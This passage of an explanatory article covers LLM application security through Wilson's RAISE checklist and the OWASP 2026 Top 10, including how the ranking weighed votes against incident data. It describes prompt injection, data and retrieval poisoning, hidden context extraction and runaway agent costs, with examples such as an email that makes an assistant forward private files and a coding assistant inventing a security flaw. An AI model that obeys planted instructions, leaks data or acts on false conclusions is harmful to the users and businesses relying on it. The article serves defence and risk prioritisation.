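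3. Apply zero trust. In security, zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the organisation's own systems. For an LLM application, this step takes in the input and output checks described earlier, and the advice on excessive agency belongs here too.
4. Manage the supply chain. The shop probably didn't train its model or write most of the software around it. It should record where the model, data and software libraries came from, and which versions it uses, so that it can respond when someone finds a fault in one of them.
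5. Test by red team. A red team attacks the application on the owner's behalf. It should test the complete system, because a model that resists an injection in isolation may behave differently with the shop's documents and tools. The shop should repeat the tests after changing the model, its instructions or its tools.
6. Monitor continuously. The shop logs prompts, answers and tool calls and looks for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in address changes. This step is closest to Exabeam's business, although David C also recommends logging.

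The order is practical because the first two steps reduce what the later ones have to protect, and a team can take them before it writes much code. But the checklist doesn't cover how much testing is enough or which step should come first when money is short. It is more useful for finding something a team has forgotten than for proving that an application is secure.

Cyber Defense Magazine named the book best "Cutting Edge Cybersecurity Book", according to Wilson's author biography at Techstrong.ai. The award recognises a timely book on a new subject, but it isn't evidence that teams using RAISE have fewer incidents.

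The book is most dated on agents, since it appeared in 2024, more than a year before the agentic list. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications in the early days of the LLM Top 10 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, while agents with lasting memory and access to files had become normal by 2026. The book does discuss excessive agency, but RAISE has no separate step for deciding whose identity an agent uses, which actions need approval, or how agents should check one another's messages. A developer can fit all of these under zero trust, but has to know to look for them.

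The book also came out just before the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Lambros warns that most companies' inventories miss the servers that provide these connections, including some that developers run on their own machines without approval. Wilson has since advised security chiefs, in an interview with the network security company SecureW2, to start with the "tractable problem" of the systems already on their networks that nobody has catalogued, monitored or tested. For a company with agents already running, that is a better starting point than RAISE's first step, which assumes that the team can still choose what it builds.

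## Deciding which risks come first: the 2026 ranking and its evidence

A team working through RAISE still has to decide what to pay for first, and OWASP's ranking is one guide. The table lists the risks in their 2026 order, with each one's rank in 2025 and, where it had a counterpart, in 2023.

| 2026 | Risk | What it means | 2025 | 2023 |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
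| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, data set or software library from outside is faulty or malicious | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the model or with the data it learns from | 4 | 3 |
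| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Nothing caps the computing a user can trigger, so bills soar or the service fails | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or programs act on a false but believable output | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | An outsider extracts instructions or other text that only the model should see | 7 | – |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document search that feeds the model returns forbidden or planted text | 8 | – |
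| 10 | Improper output handling | The application passes the model's output to another program unchecked | 5 | 2 |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, which lets software search for passages similar to a question. The 2023 edition listed poisoning as "training data poisoning", unbounded consumption as "model denial of service" and misinformation as "overreliance". The 2025 edition listed hidden context exposure as "system prompt leakage". Two entries from 2023 are no longer on the list: insecure plugin design, which ranked seventh, and model theft, which ranked tenth and is now part of unbounded consumption.

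Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, as Citadelo points out. That is a bigger rise than excessive agency's move from sixth to third, which Invicti called the biggest climb on the list. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Suppose each request leads to 50 model calls at 2p each, and the application allows a user ten requests a minute. An attacker who stays within that limit can run up £14,400 in a day. Cohen therefore recommends budgets for each user and session, and limits on an agent's steps and tool calls.

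Unbounded consumption ranked fourth in 2023, fell to tenth, and then rose to sixth. The danger itself probably didn't change that much, since ranks also depend on what voters are worried about that year and how the project words each entry.

### How the project combined votes and incidents

To test the vote, the project gathered 7,714 reported incidents from public vulnerability databases, which mostly list flaws in particular products, and from a database of harms involving AI. It used classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to identify the 6,639 reports with enough detail to use. The other 1,075, or 14%, could change the order of the rarer risks if most of them were of one kind.

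*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), by the team that built the record, sorts the incidents into 20 categories, measures how accurate the classifiers were, and uses a Bayesian model to allow for their mistakes. The team doesn't think the data can prove the experts right, and it calls the agreement between the two rankings weak. Some of the edition's publicity suggests a stronger claim.

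A simplified calculation shows why classifier accuracy matters. Suppose a classifier labels 4% of the 6,639 incidents as prompt injection, which is 266. A hand check finds that it catches half of the real injections and wrongly labels 1% of everything else. The true share is then:

(0.04 − 0.01) ÷ (0.50 − 0.01) ≈ 0.061

That is about 406 incidents, or 50% more than the raw count. A Bayesian model can also treat the two error rates as uncertain, which gives a range of plausible counts instead of one figure. If the ranges for two risks overlap heavily, the data can't show which is more common.

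The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident record for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override the practitioners' views. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incident record differed widely, but not enough to change the whole list based on imperfect data. That caution is reasonable for a first attempt, but the exact split is a judgment, and a different split could have produced a different order.

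The incident record's one-quarter weight gives it limited influence on the ranking. If the project took a weighted average of ranks, a risk would have to move four places in the incident record to change its score by one point. A risk that voters ranked ninth and that ranked second in the incident record would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, less than two points better than its score from the votes alone.

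Simple averaging would also have moved prompt injection out of first place. Infosecurity Magazine reports that raw incident counts alone would have put it outside the top ten. If it had come twelfth of the 20 categories, for example, its score would have been 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, well behind the score of 2 for a risk ranked second in both the vote and the incident record. Sensitive information disclosure seems to be such a risk, since the project describes it as the entry near the top where vote and record fully agree. To beat it, prompt injection would have needed to rank fourth or better in the record.

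The project therefore can't have just averaged the raw ranks. It may have used scores that reflected the size of each lead. If prompt injection got 100 points from the voters and 10 from the record, it would score 77.5, ahead of a rival with 70 and 80, which would score 72.5. Correcting the counts for classifier errors could also have kept prompt injection first, but only if the correction lifted it by many places. The summaries by ReversingLabs, Invicti and Citadelo give the weights but not the scale, and the weights alone don't determine which risk comes first.

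Many of the voters probably learned the subject from earlier editions, which all put prompt injection first, so their agreement in the vote partly reflects OWASP's previous rankings. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm.

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

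The project attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean examples reach the public databases. Patel agrees and takes the low count as a sign that the defenses are working.

This is hard to reconcile with what others in the project think of those defences. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at a conference in June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. Wilson believes attackers are improving faster than the models. If they are right, good filters are unlikely to be the main reason for the low count. Containment might be, because a successful injection that can't reach anything valuable leaves little to report. But then there should still be many incidents at companies that neglect containment.

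At least three other explanations are possible. Companies may not notice injections, or may not disclose those they find. The databases may also be a poor place to look, because they suit flaws that one manufacturer can fix in one product, whereas every language model is open to injection. The project had already encountered this mismatch with the CVE catalogue.

The third possibility is that the record lists the injections as other risks. If an attacker's email makes an assistant forward private files, the incident is a prompt injection, a disclosure of sensitive information and a case of excessive agency. A classifier that sorts incidents by their result will count it as one of the last two. Those are the two high-ranking risks on which the vote and the record match best, so some of their incidents may well have begun as injections.

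These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What investigators would find if it were true |
|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many blocked attempts in companies' logs, and far more incidents where defences are poor |
| Missed or unreported attacks | Many more injections in private investigations than in public databases, and a jump in reports when logging improves |
| The choice of databases | Very different rankings from the vulnerability databases and the AI-harm database |
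| Classification errors | Injections filed under other headings, once people reread a sample and noted cause and result separately |

The project could test the last two with the incidents it already has, but the others need evidence from inside companies. Until somebody collects it, the low count is poor evidence that defences work. A high count would also have supported ranking prompt injection first, so the project can't treat a low count as support for that ranking without separate evidence of attacks that were stopped.

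Ranking prompt injection first is still defensible on other grounds. It affects any application that reads untrusted text, has no complete fix, and lets attackers cause several of the other harms on the list.

### When a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the practitioners' vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti describes this as the widest gap on the list. The final ranking moved it up only from ninth to seventh.

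The 2025 edition of the Top 10 replaced overreliance with misinformation, moving the emphasis from users who trust the model too much to a model that produces false information (Fngi, 2026, *Day 6｜OWASP LLM Top 10 對照 GCP Security 控制項*). The 2026 edition goes further because a model's output may now go straight into another program.

A shop's assistant might wrongly conclude that a parcel is lost. If it can only chat, the customer gets a false answer and may soon find the parcel on the doorstep. If it can also issue refunds and order replacements, the shop pays for both before anyone has read the answer. This can happen without an attacker, and every permission may be appropriate to the assistant's job.

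An agent has more chances to make a mistake in a longer task. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. A later step may also build on an earlier error. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time.

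Citadelo reports that OWASP advises putting a check between a model's claim and any action based on it. The shop's software could look up the parcel in the courier's records before allowing a refund. Asking the model whether it is sure would be a much weaker check.

The record may show that voters underrate misinformation, but it may also exaggerate the problem. Journalists can easily see and quote a public chatbot's false answers, so an AI-harm database is likely to collect many of them. An injection inside a company's systems leaves much less for outsiders to find. The project's argument about wrong actions also depends on how many false outputs led software to act, and the total doesn't separate these from outputs that only misled a reader.

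### Criticism of the categories

Some practitioners doubt that misinformation belongs on a security list. One of them, rharang, worked on the previous version of the list but not on the 2025 one. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, he considers misinformation a real problem but "not really strictly a security issue". His larger complaint is that the list's titles, threats and recommended defences often don't match.

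He thinks the 2025 edition doesn't separate data poisoning clearly enough from supply chain risks, and that its entry on poisoning leaves out the most important defence, controlling who can change the training data. He would divide vector and embedding weaknesses among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain. He also argues that the real danger in "system prompt leakage" is putting secrets in the prompt or relying on it for security, not the leak itself, because developers should assume that outsiders can read it.

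The 2026 edition addresses the substance of that last point. Hidden context exposure now covers tool descriptions and retrieved documents as well as the developer's instructions, and OWASP tells practitioners to treat none of it as secret. Other complaints still apply, since poisoning and supply chain remain separate entries and Invicti describes the scope of vector and embedding weaknesses as unchanged.

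Overlapping categories also make the ranking less reliable. If 300 incidents involved an attacker planting text in the documents that an application searches, one reader might count them as prompt injection, another as poisoning, and a third as a vector weakness. That choice could change the order of the three entries. Rharang suggests a workable rule, which is to count an incident as poisoning if the attacker adds junk for the system to repeat, and as prompt injection if the attacker is trying to control the output precisely.

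*Securing AI Systems* (2025), an academic guide to attacks, praises the list's clarity but notes that it isn't designed to classify attackers' tactics in detail and may be less useful for AI systems that aren't language models. The new edition partly addresses the first limitation with an appendix that links the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The titles alone are still a poor checklist, since the full document has grown from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo.

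Rharang still thinks the list does more good than harm, because it alerts people to risks they may not know about. For example, before reading the 2026 edition, an author called Eric, writing on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, listed prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much as the risks he thought most important. He hadn't thought of supply chains, poisoning, runaway consumption or misinformation.

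### Reordering the list for one system

A lower rank doesn't necessarily mean a smaller risk. Improper output handling dropped the most in this edition, from fifth to tenth, although its entry grew. Patel told ReversingLabs that it fell because the entries above it had become more urgent: "It is a relative move on a crowded list." A developer who stopped encoding a model's output because of the new ranking would reintroduce an old and well-understood vulnerability. Encoding is also reliable and takes little effort, which is a good reason to do it early.

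The edition includes a diagram that is more useful than the ranking for deciding which risks to address first. As Eric describes it, the outer ring shows how attackers get in, the middle ring shows what makes an attack worse, and the centre shows the final harm. Excessive agency and improper output handling are in the middle ring, though the diagram marks both as belonging to more than one ring. Attacks move inward, but defenders start at the centre by deciding which harm would be worst for them. Eric concludes that no single order of repairs suits everyone.

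Frequency alone is a poor guide to which risks should come first, because it can rank a less costly problem above a more costly one. An error that happens 20 times a year and costs £50 each time costs £1,000 a year. A leak with a 1% annual chance of exposing 100,000 records, at £10 a record, has an expected cost of £10,000 a year, but most years' incident logs would not include it.

Four invented systems show how far the order can change:

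| System | Harm to avoid most | Risks to address first |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot that answers questions about medicines and has no tools | A patient takes the wrong dose | Misinformation, then poisoning of its sources |
| Shop assistant that reads orders and issues refunds | An attacker steals customer data or money | Excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and prompt injection |
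| Research agent that runs overnight on paid computing | A loop uses up the year's budget | Unbounded consumption, then excessive agency |
| Internal tool built on a model downloaded from the internet | Somebody has hidden harmful behaviour in the model | Supply chain, then data and model poisoning |

Eric also groups the risks by the kind of defence they need. Narrow permissions, access checks outside the model and careful handling of output provide much of the defence against six of them: prompt injection, information disclosure, excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. Supply chain and poisoning risks need control over where models and data come from. Unbounded consumption needs spending limits, and misinformation needs checks on whether claims are true. A team that has worked hard on permissions may therefore gain more from starting on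 one of the other four than from perfecting its defence against the top-ranked risk.
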